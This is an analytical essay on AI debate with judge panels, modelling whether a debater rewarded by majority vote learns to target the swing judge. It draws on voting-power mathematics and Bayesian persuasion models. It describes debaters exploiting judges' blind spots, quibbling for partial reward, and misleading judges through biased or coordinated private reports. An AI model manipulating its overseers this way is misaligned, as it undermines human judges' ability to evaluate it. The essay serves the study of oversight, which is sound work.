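# Targeting the swing judge when AI debates are decided by majority vote

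## AI debate, judge panels and the majority verdict

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue over the answer, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Training then rewards the winner, which makes whatever it did more likely next time. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

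Some researchers propose replacing the single judge with a panel whose members vote separately. If the majority decides, a debater (the AI system that argues a side) gains nothing from votes beyond the ones it needs. It would seem to do best by aiming at the swing judge, who is likely to decide the result and has not firmly made up their mind. How much a debater can gain this way depends on how much one judge's vote matters and how far an argument can move that judge.

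### The debate game

In Irving and colleagues' version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who has won. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so each debater maximises its own probability of winning. The reward is not based on whether an answer is true, because in the cases that matter nobody has the correct answer to check against.

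The hope that honest answers will still win rests on the claim that, in a debate, lying is harder than refuting a lie. The 2018 paper illustrates this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can assess just the point where the debate ends, rather than every consideration that bears on Alaska and Bali, provided each debater would have attacked any weaker point along the way.

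Whether real judges are good enough for this is an empirical question, as the paper states, and its own experiment was small. The judge was a program that recognises handwritten digits from six visible pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When two debaters chose them, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit, the true side won 88.9% of the time.

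### One debate before three judges

Suppose two debaters argue before a panel of three judges about whether a city should ban private cars from its centre, a question with no answer key. Ruth cycles to work and already favours the ban. Omar runs a furniture shop in the centre and opposes it. Lena lives in the suburbs, drives in twice a week to look after her father, and could vote either way. The judges differ in their leaning, which is how strongly a judge favours one side before hearing the arguments. All three read the same transcript and vote without conferring.

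The pro-ban debater opens with air quality and road injuries. Its opponent replies that shops will lose customers who arrive by car, and that people with caring duties will be stranded. The pro-ban debater chooses to answer the point about caring duties rather than dispute the trade figures, which are Omar's worry. It says the ban can exempt registered carers and a park-and-ride bus can serve everyone else. The opponent points out that nobody has funded the bus. The pro-ban debater concedes this and proposes that the ban start only once the bus is running. Ruth and Lena vote for the ban and Omar votes against it, so the pro-ban side wins 2 to 1.

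The reply about carers may well be a good argument, but it was also the reply most likely to matter to Lena, the one judge whose vote was open. The transcript alone does not show whether the debater chose it for its merit or for its effect on her, and a debater with either motive would often choose the same reply.

### Why use a panel, and what the majority rule throws away

In mathematics or programming, a checker can often mark an answer right or wrong, and training can use that mark as the reward. The car ban has no such checker. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a blog post about work at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that nearly all tasks have some element that can't be checked this way, and that a judge's opinion is then the only practical source of reward. The quality of training then depends on the quality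 of the judging.

A single judge is an unreliable basis for deciding a debate. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as ways in which human raters go wrong. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) observes that exposing an opponent's mistake achieves little if the judge fails to recognise it. Inconsistent judging is also a problem. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a mathematical study of debate as a way of learning, finds that noise in the judge's feedback can reduce accuracy disproportionately.

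Irving and colleagues worried particularly about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. The first remedy they list is a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges. If judges err independently, three who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time. On a question like the car ban, where part of the disagreement is about values, a panel also prevents any one person's priorities from settling the matter.

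Independence is a strong assumption, though. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argued that debaters can steer their arguments towards a judge's blind spots. He offered juries as a partial remedy that helps when jurors' errors are fairly unrelated but can make matters worse when jurors share a bias.

A panel also creates an incentive that a single judge does not. Under a majority verdict, the side with more than half the votes wins. If a debater's reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, it receives 1 whether the vote is 3 to 0 or 2 to 1, and 0 whether it is 1 to 2 or 0 to 3. The reward changes only when the debater goes from one vote to two. The pro-ban debater would have received no extra reward for persuading Omar as well.

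If debaters are instead rewarded by their share of the vote, each of three votes is worth a third of the reward, no matter who casts it or how the others vote. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the blog account, used a scheme of this type. The same AI judge made eight independent decisions on each debate, and the debater's reward was the fraction it won, so six out of eight earned 0.75. In the paper's transcripts, one debater, whose job was to criticise a solution, learned to quibble over ambiguous wording in the question. The quibbles occasionally earned a fraction of the reward but rarely won a majority, so under a strict majority rule they would mostly have earned nothing.

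Irving and colleagues recognized that all-or-nothing rewards distort play. A losing debater has reason to gamble, perhaps by misleading the judge, because a worse defeat carries no extra penalty. They suggested letting the judge award a graded score between −1 and 1, but noted that this makes the judge's task harder. A panel's margin provides a rough graded score without that extra work, but a majority rule discards it. A designer can instead let the majority settle the answer and the vote share set the reward. This removes only part of the incentive to single out a judge. The debater no longer cares whose vote decides, but it still gains most from targeting whichever judge is easiest to move.

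### Optimising against the verdict

A debater will end up targeting Lena, the swing judge, even if no one tells it to, as long as some process generates many possible arguments and keeps those that win.

The simplest such process is best-of-N, which selects the best of several drafts. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had a language model write several candidate arguments for its turn. They paired each one with a dummy argument for the opponent, asked a second model standing in for the judge how likely it was to side with the debater, and used the top-scoring candidate in the debate. The gains were largest when the stand-in was the same model as the actual judge. This is suggestive for targeting, since a close match between the selector and the particular judge increased the gains.

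Arcadia Alignment, a research group, worked out the pressure that this selection exerts in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). Rank a pool of *N* drafts by the judge's score, from 1 for the worst to *N* for the best, and let the selector draw *n* of them at random, with replacement, and keep the highest. The draft of rank *r* then comes out on top with probability

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

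In a pool of 50 drafts, the best one has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. In the group's experiments, the debater's win rate rose by more than 20 percentage points as the number of drafts grew, while in some settings its answers became less accurate.

For a panel, the same procedure would score each draft by its chance of winning a majority verdict. Suppose the pro-ban debater has two drafts and a forecast of how each judge would vote after reading either one. Suppose also that the votes are independent once the judges have read the transcript. The numbers are invented.

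| | Broad draft | Draft about carers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Ruth votes for the ban | 95% | 90% |
| Chance that Lena votes for the ban | 50% | 65% |
| Chance that Omar votes for the ban | 15% | 5% |
| Expected number of votes | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Chance of a majority | 55% | 60% |

A selector rewarded for vote share would score the two drafts equally. A selector rewarded for the majority verdict picks the draft about carers, even though that draft does worse with both of the other judges. The procedure contains no instruction to target anyone, and nothing in it represents Lena as the swing judge.

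Reinforcement learning gradually trains a model to produce the kind of statements that best-of-N would select. After each debate, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make statements followed by reward more probable. In self-play, one model argues both sides, so its opponent improves as it does. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was an early application of this method to debate. At Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues told the critic in some runs to act as an honest broker, confirming correct solutions and attacking only real flaws, and in others to make the strongest case against the solution. Both versions ended up equally adversarial, which suggests that instructions may matter little after training on reward. This is good evidence that a debater's conduct follows its reward, but much weaker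 evidence about targeting, since all eight votes came from one judge model and there was no swing judge to find.

So far, most evidence that debate training works comes from tasks with checkable answers. Kenton and colleagues call transfer to other questions the most critical open problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helped on code and logic puzzles only when the critic could tell correct from incorrect answers better than the judge could alone. That condition is hard even to state for the car ban. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, but studied the debaters' beliefs rather than the judges' votes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe earlier debate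 experiments as relying on one judge per debate, and introduce panels of AI judges with built-in splits of 2 to 1 and 4 to 3.

### The three premises

The claim that a debater gains from aiming at the swing judge breaks down into three premises:

1. The debater can tell which judge is likely to decide the verdict.
2. It can move that judge more than a good general argument would.
3. Doing so costs it little with the other judges.

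To tell which judge will decide the verdict, a debater needs information about the particular people on the panel. In the car debate, that information came from the forecasts in the table, which somebody would have to supply. A debater that meets a new panel each time and learns nothing about its members can at most develop a style that suits the kind of judge who is usually in the middle. A fixed panel of AI judges is far more exposed, because the debater faces the same voters through thousands of rounds of training. The nearest human parallel is a court with a known swing justice, where lawyers can study years of past votes. Voting models also give the probability that any one vote is pivotal, meaning that it decides the verdict given how the others vote. Carro and colleagues recorded each judge's prior beliefs but did not disclose them to the debaters, so their panels leave mostly untested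 the premise that a debater can tell who will decide.

A debater that identifies Lena as the swing judge may still be unable to persuade her. She is about equally likely to vote either way, but she may have weighed the question for years and still find the two sides evenly matched, in which case one more argument will shift her very little. Targeting helps only if it moves her further than the best argument addressed to nobody in particular would have. Campaign experiments measure how strongly persuasion affects voters near the middle. Experiments with tailored messages, which are written to fit the recipient, come closer to this comparison because many of them test the tailored message against a strong generic one.

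How much support a passage aimed at one judge loses among the others depends on who sees it. In the debate game as Irving and colleagues designed it, every judge sees every statement, unlike a campaign leaflet sent to a single household. Ruth and Omar therefore read the passage about carers too, as does the opponent, who is free to answer it. The table assumed that the passage lowered Ruth's chance of voting for the ban by only five points. If it had lowered her chance by twenty points, to 75%, the chance of a majority would have dropped to 51%, and the selector would have kept the broad draft. Two kinds of research are relevant to this assumption: formal models of persuasion that compare shared arguments with separate ones, and experiments in which a whole panel reads one transcript.

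## What one judge's vote is worth: the mathematics

A debater has reason to single out Lena only if her vote is worth more to it than Ruth's or Omar's. The oldest relevant result is the median voter theorem, which the economist Duncan Black proved in 1948.

### The median voter theorem

Black studied a committee that chooses among many proposals. His theorem needs four conditions:

1. The options lie in order along a single line, as possible school-leaving ages do.
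2. Each member has single-peaked preferences, meaning a favourite option and less and less liking for the others as they get further from it on either side.
3. The number of members is odd.
4. The committee compares every option with every other, and members vote according to their real preferences.

The median member's favourite option then beats any other option by a majority.

Suppose a committee is deciding how many days a week to close the city centre to cars, and Ruth wants seven, Lena two and Omar none. Two days beats five, because Lena and Omar both prefer it, and it beats one, because Lena and Ruth do. The same proof works for larger committees, because the median member and everyone on one side of the median form a majority against any option on the other side. *Duncan Black* (Vlek, 2009) notes that the exact shape of the preferences has no influence on the result. If Ruth's favourite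 fell from seven days to three, the committee would still choose two. With an even number of members, the two middle favourites can tie, and a chair has to decide. Anthony Downs later applied the same idea to competition between political parties.

A debate panel usually chooses between two fixed sides, so it needs a slightly different version. Suppose each judge has a leaning, positive if the judge favours the debater's side and negative if not, and an argument adds the same amount to every judge's leaning. A judge votes for the debater if the total is above zero. If the median judge's total is above zero, so are the totals of all the judges who lean further towards the debater, and together they form a majority. If it is not, the median judge and all the judges who lean further against the debater vote for the other side, and they also form a majority. The debater therefore wins exactly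 when it wins the median judge's vote.

In this version, the median judge has all the weight, but the debater has no reason to tailor its arguments. If every argument moves all the judges equally, the best argument for Lena is also the best one for Ruth and Omar. The debater can use the fact that Lena is the median only to work out how strong its argument has to be. Targeting helps only if some arguments move some judges more than others, and even then the median judge may not be the only target. Suppose five judges have leanings of 2, −1, −2, −3 and −4. The median judge is at −2, but a debater that could persuade judges one at a time would also need to win over the judge at −1.

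### Adding chance

Even someone who knows each judge's leaning can't be certain how that judge will vote. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that judge *i* votes for the debater, and assume for now that the votes are independent once the judges have read the transcript. The panel has an odd number of judges, *n*, and *k* = (*n* − 1)/2 is half the number of judges other than *i*.

The debater can win in two ways. More than *k* of the other judges may vote for it, in which case judge *i* makes no difference. Or exactly *k* of them may do so, in which case it wins if judge *i* also votes for it. So

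Pr(win) = Pr(more than *k* others vote for it) + *p*ᵢ × Pr(exactly *k* others vote for it).

The two probabilities on the right depend only on the other judges. Raising *p*ᵢ by one percentage point therefore raises the chance of winning by one point times the probability that the others split evenly. This probability, called judge *i*'s pivot probability, does not depend on *p*ᵢ, so a judge who is almost sure to vote for the debater can have a higher pivot probability than one who is undecided.

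*The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) defines a voter's power as the probability that a side wins if the voter supports it, minus the probability that it wins if the voter opposes it. This comparison holds all the other votes fixed, so it leaves out anything that one judge's vote might reveal about the rest.

The formula also explains the forecasts in the car debate. With the broad draft, Ruth and Omar have an 81.5% chance of voting on opposite sides. The draft about carers raises Lena's chance of voting for the ban from 50% to 65%, which by itself would add 12 points to the chance of a majority. But that draft also loses some support from Ruth and Omar, which removes about 7 of those points.

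### The Penrose-Banzhaf index

Many studies of voting power use a simpler measure, the Penrose-Banzhaf index. Kirsch's *A Mathematical View on Voting and Power* defines it as the share of all possible combinations of votes in which a given voter could change the result by switching sides. This equals the pivot probability when every other voter decides by tossing a fair coin.

The index helps analyse voting rules, particularly those that give some voters more votes than others. Kirsch gives the example of the Council of the European Economic Community, where until 1973 Luxembourg had one vote out of 17 and a proposal needed 12. Every other country had two or four votes, so their votes for a proposal always added up to an even number. Luxembourg could therefore never turn 11 votes into 12, so its index was zero. Giving extra votes to more reliable judges could leave another judge without influence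 in the same way.

But the index is the same for every judge on a panel where each has one vote. It measures the voting power the rule gives a judge, without any information about the people on the panel, so it cannot distinguish Lena from Ruth. Gelman and colleagues object to the coin-toss assumption for elections too, because actual results are much less close than it predicts. A debater choosing a target needs the pivot probabilities for the actual panel.

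### A panel with one judge in the middle

Suppose three judges will vote for the debater with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The middle judge is pivotal if the other two disagree, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Each outer judge is pivotal with probability 0.50, because the middle judge is equally likely to vote either way.

These figures give the value of an extra percentage point of support. But an argument is unlikely to add the same number of points for every judge, since a judge already at 90% has little room to rise. A common model instead uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0 at 50% and about 2.2 at 90%. If an argument adds a small amount *d* to a judge's log-odds, the judge's probability rises by about *p*(1 − *p*)*d*. Multiplying that rise by the pivot probability gives the gain in the chance of winning.

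| Judge's chance of voting for the debater | Pivot probability | Rise in that chance | Gain under a majority verdict | Gain if the score is the average vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.09*d* | 0.045*d* | 0.030*d* |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.25*d* | 0.205*d* | 0.083*d* |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09*d* | 0.045*d* | 0.030*d* |

A push of 0.2, for example, moves the middle judge from 50% to 55% and adds about four percentage points to the debater's chance of winning. The same push on either outer judge adds about one point.

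The middle judge is thus 4.6 times as good a target as either of the others, but only part of this advantage comes from the majority rule. If the score were the average vote, the middle judge would still be 2.8 times as responsive, because the same argument moves an undecided judge further. The majority rule multiplies that by 1.64, the ratio of the two pivot probabilities.

The table also shows how much more persuasive a tailored argument must be to beat a general one. A general argument that pushes all three judges by *d* gains 0.295*d*. An argument that pushes only the middle judge gains 0.205 for each unit of push, so it must push that judge 1.44 times as far to match the general argument. If the score were the average vote, it would have to push that judge 1.72 times as far. The majority rule lowers this threshold, but an argument that is only slightly more persuasive to the middle judge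 and does nothing for the others is still worse than a general one.

How much the middle judge stands out depends heavily on where the other two are.

| Panel | Middle judge's pivot probability | Each outer judge's pivot probability | Middle judge's gain divided by an outer judge's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 4.6 |
| 0.988, 0.5, 0.012 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 40 |

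The first panel has a median judge, but there is hardly any reason to target them. On the last panel, the outer judges have twice the log-odds of those in the row above, and the result is close to the version without chance, in which only the median judge matters. *Super Medians* (Epstein and Jacobi, 2008) argues similarly that a median justice on the US Supreme Court is powerful when the nearest colleagues on both sides are ideologically distant, because it is then harder for either camp to assemble a majority without the median.

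### When the undecided judge is rarely pivotal

On the three-judge panel, the median judge was also the undecided judge and the one most likely to be pivotal. On other panels, these can be different judges. One example is a panel of five judges who vote for the debater with probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, where the debater wins 93% of the time.

| Judge's chance of voting for the debater | Pivot probability | Rise in that chance | Gain under a majority verdict |
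|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (each of three judges) | 0.48 | 0.048*d* | 0.023*d* |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.25*d* | 0.032*d* |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.048*d* | 0.003*d* |

The median judge here is one of the three at 0.95. The undecided judge is pivotal only if the other four split evenly, and they usually split 3 to 1 in the debater's favour. Each of the three supporters is pivotal far more often, because the debater needs all of them whenever the undecided judge and the opponent's supporter both vote against it. No one on this panel fits the description of a swing judge very well, since the judges most likely to be pivotal are already committed.

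Even so, the undecided judge is a slightly better target for a small push than a supporter, because the same push changes the undecided judge's probability by about five times as many percentage points. The ranking would reverse if an argument added the same number of points to any judge's probability. Each supporter would then be almost four times as good a target as the undecided judge.

The best judge to target also depends on which debater is arguing and how far an argument can move a judge. Suppose an argument can shift a judge's log-odds by 1, enough to take an undecided judge from 50% to either 73% or 27%. The leading debater raises its chance of winning by 3.0 points if it targets the undecided judge, but only 1.5 if it targets one of its own supporters. Its opponent also gains 3.0 points from the undecided judge, but gains 3.6 from targeting one of the leader's supporters, whose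 chance of voting for the leader falls from 95% to 87%. A debater that is well behind may therefore gain more by targeting one of its rival's supporters than by targeting the undecided judge.

The log-odds model also assumes that the same argument pushes every judge equally hard, although an undecided judge need not be a persuadable one. To allow for this, give each judge a sensitivity *s*ᵢ, which scales the push. The gain from targeting judge *i* is then approximately

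pivot probability × *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) × *s*ᵢ × *d*.

On the five-judge panel, the undecided judge is the best target for a small push unless they are less than 70% as sensitive as a supporter. On the panel of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, that threshold drops to 22% of the others' sensitivity, so the middle judge can be much harder to persuade and still be the best target.

Gelman and colleagues suggest that an election campaign might similarly be expected to direct its effort according to the probability that a vote is decisive multiplied by the number of votes that each unit of spending changes. They add that competition complicates this, since both sides are choosing where to campaign. Voting theory can be used to calculate the pivot probability from a forecast of the votes, but only experiments on persuasion can measure sensitivity.

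### Larger panels

Adding judges makes each vote less likely to decide the verdict. If every judge is equally likely to vote either way, the pivot probability is the chance that 2*k* coin tosses produce exactly *k* heads:

(2*k*)! / (*k*! × *k*! × 4ᵏ).

If the other judges vote independently and are equally likely to choose either side, the probability that one judge's vote decides the majority is 0.50 for three judges, 0.375 for five, 0.31 for seven and 0.27 for nine. Kirsch shows that for large panels this probability is close to 0.8 divided by the square root of the number of judges, so a panel must be four times as large to halve it. If the debater's reward is instead its share of the vote, one vote out of nine adds 0.11 to the reward. Enlarging a panel therefore reduces the expected effect of a single vote more slowly under majority rule than under a vote-share reward.

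The decline is steeper if the whole panel leans towards one side. If each judge has a 70% chance of voting for that side, the pivot probability falls from 0.42 on a panel of three to 0.14 on a panel of nine.

Pivot probabilities also differ less between judges on a larger panel. Suppose the panel of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 grows to nine, with three judges of each type. An undecided judge now has a pivot probability of 0.39, and each of the others 0.33. The gap is small because removing one judge from nine changes the balance among the rest much less than removing one from three. For a small push, an undecided judge is still 3.2 times as good a target as a committed one, but nearly all of that comes from indecision. The majority rule increases the undecided judge's advantage by only 16%, compared with 64% on the panel of three. There are also three undecided judges now, and a case tailored to one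 may not move the other two.

### Correlated votes

Judges with the same training or the same blind spots will often vote alike, and this changes the pivot probabilities. Kirsch describes a model in which every judge has the same probability *q* of voting for the debater on a given question. The judges vote independently once *q* is fixed, but *q* varies from one question to the next. If *q* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the pivot probability averages exactly 1/*n*.

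| Number of judges | Pivot probability with independent, evenly divided votes | Pivot probability with a shared tendency |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

The last column also gives the Shapley-Shubik index, another standard measure, for a panel with equal votes. To calculate it, one calls the voters in random order and counts how often a particular voter settles the result. Kurz and Napel (2018), in *The roll call interpretation of the Shapley value*, show that this reading allows votes to depend on one another as long as they are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two voters leaves the probabilities unchanged. Ruth and Omar are not exchangeable, so the index is no more help than Penrose-Banzhaf in choosing between them.

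Election results look more like the last column than the middle one. Gelman and colleagues examined state-level margins in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. The typical margin, as a share of the vote, shrank in proportion to the number of voters raised to the power −0.16, much more slowly than the power −0.5 expected if voters tossed independent coins. By their approximation, the chance of casting a decisive vote is therefore almost inversely proportional to the size of the electorate.

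An average over many questions can mislead a debater, however, because the shared tendency has a particular value on each question, and the debater may be able to guess it. With nine judges, the pivot probability is 0.27 when *q* is 0.5, the same as for independent votes, but only about 0.005 when *q* is 0.9. With a correlated panel, a single vote is therefore very unlikely to decide many of the debates but has a substantial chance of deciding some.

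Judges may also influence each other directly, for example by discussing the case before voting. Kirsch represents this with the Curie-Weiss model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. In this model, more lopsided combinations of votes are more probable, and a parameter β sets the strength of this effect. On a panel of three with no overall lean, the pivot probability is 2/(3 + e^(4β/3)), which equals 0.50 when β is 0, 0.29 when β is 1 and 0.12 when β is 2. But pivot probability is an incomplete guide to targeting on such a panel, because a judge whom the debater persuades may then persuade the others.

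In the extreme case where all the judges always agree, no single vote is ever pivotal, but a persuasive debater can still sway the panel. If the judges are copies of one AI model, an argument that works on one of them will probably work on all of them, and the panel behaves much like a single judge. In Kenton and colleagues' training scheme, exploiting a weakness of the judge model would have affected all eight verdicts. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly the votes of different AI models are correlated.

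Correlation makes much less difference when the judges on either side of the middle are firmly opposed. On the panel of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the middle judge's pivot probability is the probability that the other two disagree. It ranges from 0.80, when those two are as positively correlated as their individual probabilities allow, to 1.00, when they are as negatively correlated as possible.

### Judges who differ in more than one way

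So far we have described each judge by a single number, the leaning. When judges weigh several considerations, there may be no median judge. Suppose the city can ban cars, charge them or do nothing. Ruth prefers the ban, then the charge, then doing nothing. Lena prefers the charge, then doing nothing, then the ban. Omar prefers doing nothing, then the ban, then the charge. He ranks the ban above the charge because the ban comes with compensation for shops, while the charge would drive customers away without any. The ban then beats the charge, the charge beats doing nothing, and doing nothing beats the ban, each by 2 to 1. Black's theorem does not apply because Omar's preferences are not single-peaked on a line from doing nothing to a ban.

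Such cycles are hard to avoid when options vary along two or more dimensions. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a position no majority would abandon generally exists only if the voters who prefer a different position can be paired so that the two in each pair pull in exactly opposite directions. In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved that without such a position, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, at least when voters prefer options closer to their own ideal point. Whoever controls the order of the votes can then control the outcome.

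*Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) offers a partial replacement for the median result. It shows that, under certain conditions on voters' preferences, no alternative can defeat the mean voter's favourite position if it needs 64% of the vote to win. That threshold is higher than a simple majority, and the conditions concern how preferences are spread across an electorate, which a panel of three or five judges may not resemble.

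A debate between two fixed answers cannot produce a cycle. *Complexities of Majority Voting* explains that a single issue with exactly two options is the only case in which there must be a unique majority. Cycles matter more if the debaters choose their own answers. On a question with many possible answers, a debater that could predict its opponent's answer might look for another that a majority of the panel prefers to it, and one would usually exist.

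Even with two fixed sides, which judge is the median can depend on the subject of the debate. On air quality, Ruth is the most favourable to the car ban and Omar the least, with Lena between them. On the cost of the park-and-ride bus, the order may be different. Lena would use the bus every week, whereas Ruth would pay for it through her taxes and never ride it. If Omar objects to the cost more than Ruth does, Ruth becomes the median judge. *The Supreme Court's Many Median Justices* (Lauderdale and Clark, 2012) similarly finds that the median justice on the US Supreme Court varies with the area of law. The debater can therefore influence who the swing judge is by choosing which subject to press. It also needs to know the judges better, because their votes on one subject may identify the wrong target on another.

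## Models of persuading a majority: shared arguments, separate arguments and rival persuaders

In the voting calculations, an argument moved a judge by a given amount, and the problem was which judge to target. This left out how an argument moves a judge, and why judges would respond to a debater that gains only from winning. Models of Bayesian persuasion, which the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, address both. A sender chooses what evidence to produce, and the receivers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule before they act. The sender cannot falsify a result, but it can pick a test that often comes out in its favour. It commits to the test in advance and the receivers know which test it picked, so a favourable result moves them only as far as the evidence warrants.

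### One message for the whole panel

Suppose the vote on the car ban depends on one claim, that shops in the centre will keep their trade. Ruth, Lena and Omar each start by thinking there is a 30% chance that the claim is true. Ruth will vote for the ban if her belief reaches 40%, Lena if hers reaches 50% and Omar if his reaches 80%. With no further evidence, all three vote against it. If the pro-ban debater revealed whether the claim is true, it would win 30% of the time.

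A study with a known bias does better. In 1,000 cases like this one, the claim would be true in 300. The debater commissions a study that gives a favourable report in all 300 of those cases and in 300 of the 700 where the claim is false. A judge who reads a favourable report knows that half of such reports are correct, so she puts the probability that the claim is true at exactly 50%. Ruth and Lena then vote for the ban, which wins in 600 of the 1,000 cases.

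No other public message can improve on this. Averaged over all the reports the judges might read, their beliefs must equal the 30% they started with. The ban wins only when the shared belief is at least 50%, which is Lena's threshold. If it wins with probability *W*, then 0.5*W* cannot exceed 0.3, so *W* is at most 0.3/0.5 = 0.60. The calculation uses only Lena's threshold, so the answer would be the same if Ruth needed 10% or 49%, and Omar 51% or 99%.

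The 60% is a ceiling for rational judges who hear from one unopposed debater. Real debaters don't publicly commit to how they select evidence, so a rational judge has reason to discount that evidence further. Judges who take a favourable study at face value would be easier to persuade than those in the model.

### Separate messages

A public message raises Ruth's belief to 50%, although 40% would have been enough. In *Discriminatory Persuasion*, Chan, Li and Wang (2015) describe voters like her as over-convinced and ask whether a sender could use the surplus to persuade someone else. The sender can do this by giving each judge a private report. Suppose the judges know the following scheme, but each sees only their own report and votes on their own belief.

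| Cases out of 1,000 | Is the claim true? | Who gets a favourable report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Yes | Ruth, Lena and Omar | For the ban |
| 300 | No | Ruth and Lena | For the ban |
| 75 | No | Ruth and Omar | For the ban |
| 325 | No | Nobody | Against the ban |

Lena gets a favourable report in 600 cases, and the claim is true in 300 of them, so she reaches exactly 50%. Omar gets a favourable report in 375 cases, and the claim is true in 300 of them, so he reaches 80%. Ruth gets a favourable report in 675 cases and reaches 44%, which is more than she needs. The ban now wins 67.5% of the time.

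The debater cannot do better than this, because any two votes for the ban must include Lena's or Omar's. Lena's belief drops below her threshold after more than 300 misleading reports, and Omar's drops below his after more than 75. Ruth is part of every winning majority, and the second vote comes from whichever of Lena and Omar the debater can still mislead.

Lena is therefore no longer the only judge for whom a small change in threshold matters. If her threshold fell by one percentage point, the debater's chance of winning would rise by about 1.2 points, the same as with a public message. If Omar's fell by one point, the chance would rise by about 0.5 points, whereas with a public message it would not change. The panel also becomes less accurate. It judges the claim correctly in 625 cases with private reports, but would have done so in 700 if it had ignored the debater and always voted against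 the ban.

The gap between public and private messages can be much larger. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) describes a seven-voter election in which the candidate is certain to win with private messages but can never win with public ones. No belief shared by all seven voters would give the candidate four votes, so the sender must give voters different beliefs.

In the debate game, all the judges read the same transcript, so Lena and Omar would each see the report meant for the other. The private scheme would become possible if the judges questioned the debaters separately. A weaker version might arise if the transcript was so long that the judges read different parts of it, or if a passage had a meaning that only one of them had the background to recognise.

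### Why two models rank public and private messages differently

Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that a sender does no better with private messages than with public ones and may do worse. The results differ mainly because each receiver in Wang's private case gets a separate draw from the same test. As Chan and colleagues point out, these draws are independent once the truth is fixed, whereas their own sender can coordinate which receiver gets which message.

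*Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) shows how much this matters with another example about a car ban. Three identical committee members think there is a 30% chance that the ban would benefit society, and each will vote for it if that belief reaches 50%. With a public message, the ban passes 60% of the time. This falls to 58% if the sender instead gives each member an independent report with the same bias, and rises to 75% with coordinated private reports.

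Independent reports waste votes because, when the ban is harmful, they sometimes mislead only one member, which is too few to pass it, and sometimes all three, which is one more than the sender needs. The coordinated scheme misleads exactly two members or none. Two debaters arguing in front of a panel have far less control than this, so the 75% describes what a sender with complete control of the information could achieve.

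### Judges who ask when their vote would count

So far each judge has voted sincerely, for whichever side their own belief favoured. A strategic judge also considers how the others must have voted if their own vote decides the result. In the table above, suppose Lena has a favourable report and her vote is pivotal. Ruth and Omar must then have split, which happens only in the 300 cases where the claim is false. Whenever the claim is true, the other two vote for the ban and her vote makes no difference. A strategic Lena should therefore vote against the ban despite her favourable report, and the same reasoning applies to Ruth and Omar. Economists call this the swing voter's curse.

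Kerman and colleagues asked how well a sender can do if its scheme must keep sincere voting in every member's interest. When the voting rule does not require unanimity, the best such scheme never makes any voter pivotal. On a panel of three, that leaves only unanimous votes, so private messages do no better than a public one. Private messages can do better on larger panels. With nine identical judges, the same prior of 30% and a threshold of 50%, a scheme that wins with exactly five votes when the claim is false would succeed 84% of the time against sincere judges. A scheme that wins with six votes instead would keep any judge from being pivotal and still succeed 75% of the time, compared with 60% for a public message.

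In that scheme, every judge's pivot probability is zero, yet the sender gains 15 points from separate messages because it can coordinate several votes at once rather than change one while the others stay fixed. Strategic voting also permits a less interesting equilibrium in which all the receivers vote for the sender's side whatever their messages say, since none of them can change the result alone. Kerman, Herings and Karos (2023) note this case in *Persuading Sincere and Strategic Voters* but set it aside.

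Chan, Li and Wang also allow for strategic voters, but give them different thresholds. Their sender creates several winning coalitions, each with just enough votes, and a voter who belongs to more than one cannot tell which has formed. This uncertainty limits what the voter can learn from being pivotal. The model assumes that when more voters receive favourable reports, all the reports together never make the claim look less likely to be true. Even with that restriction, coordinated private messages beat public ones.

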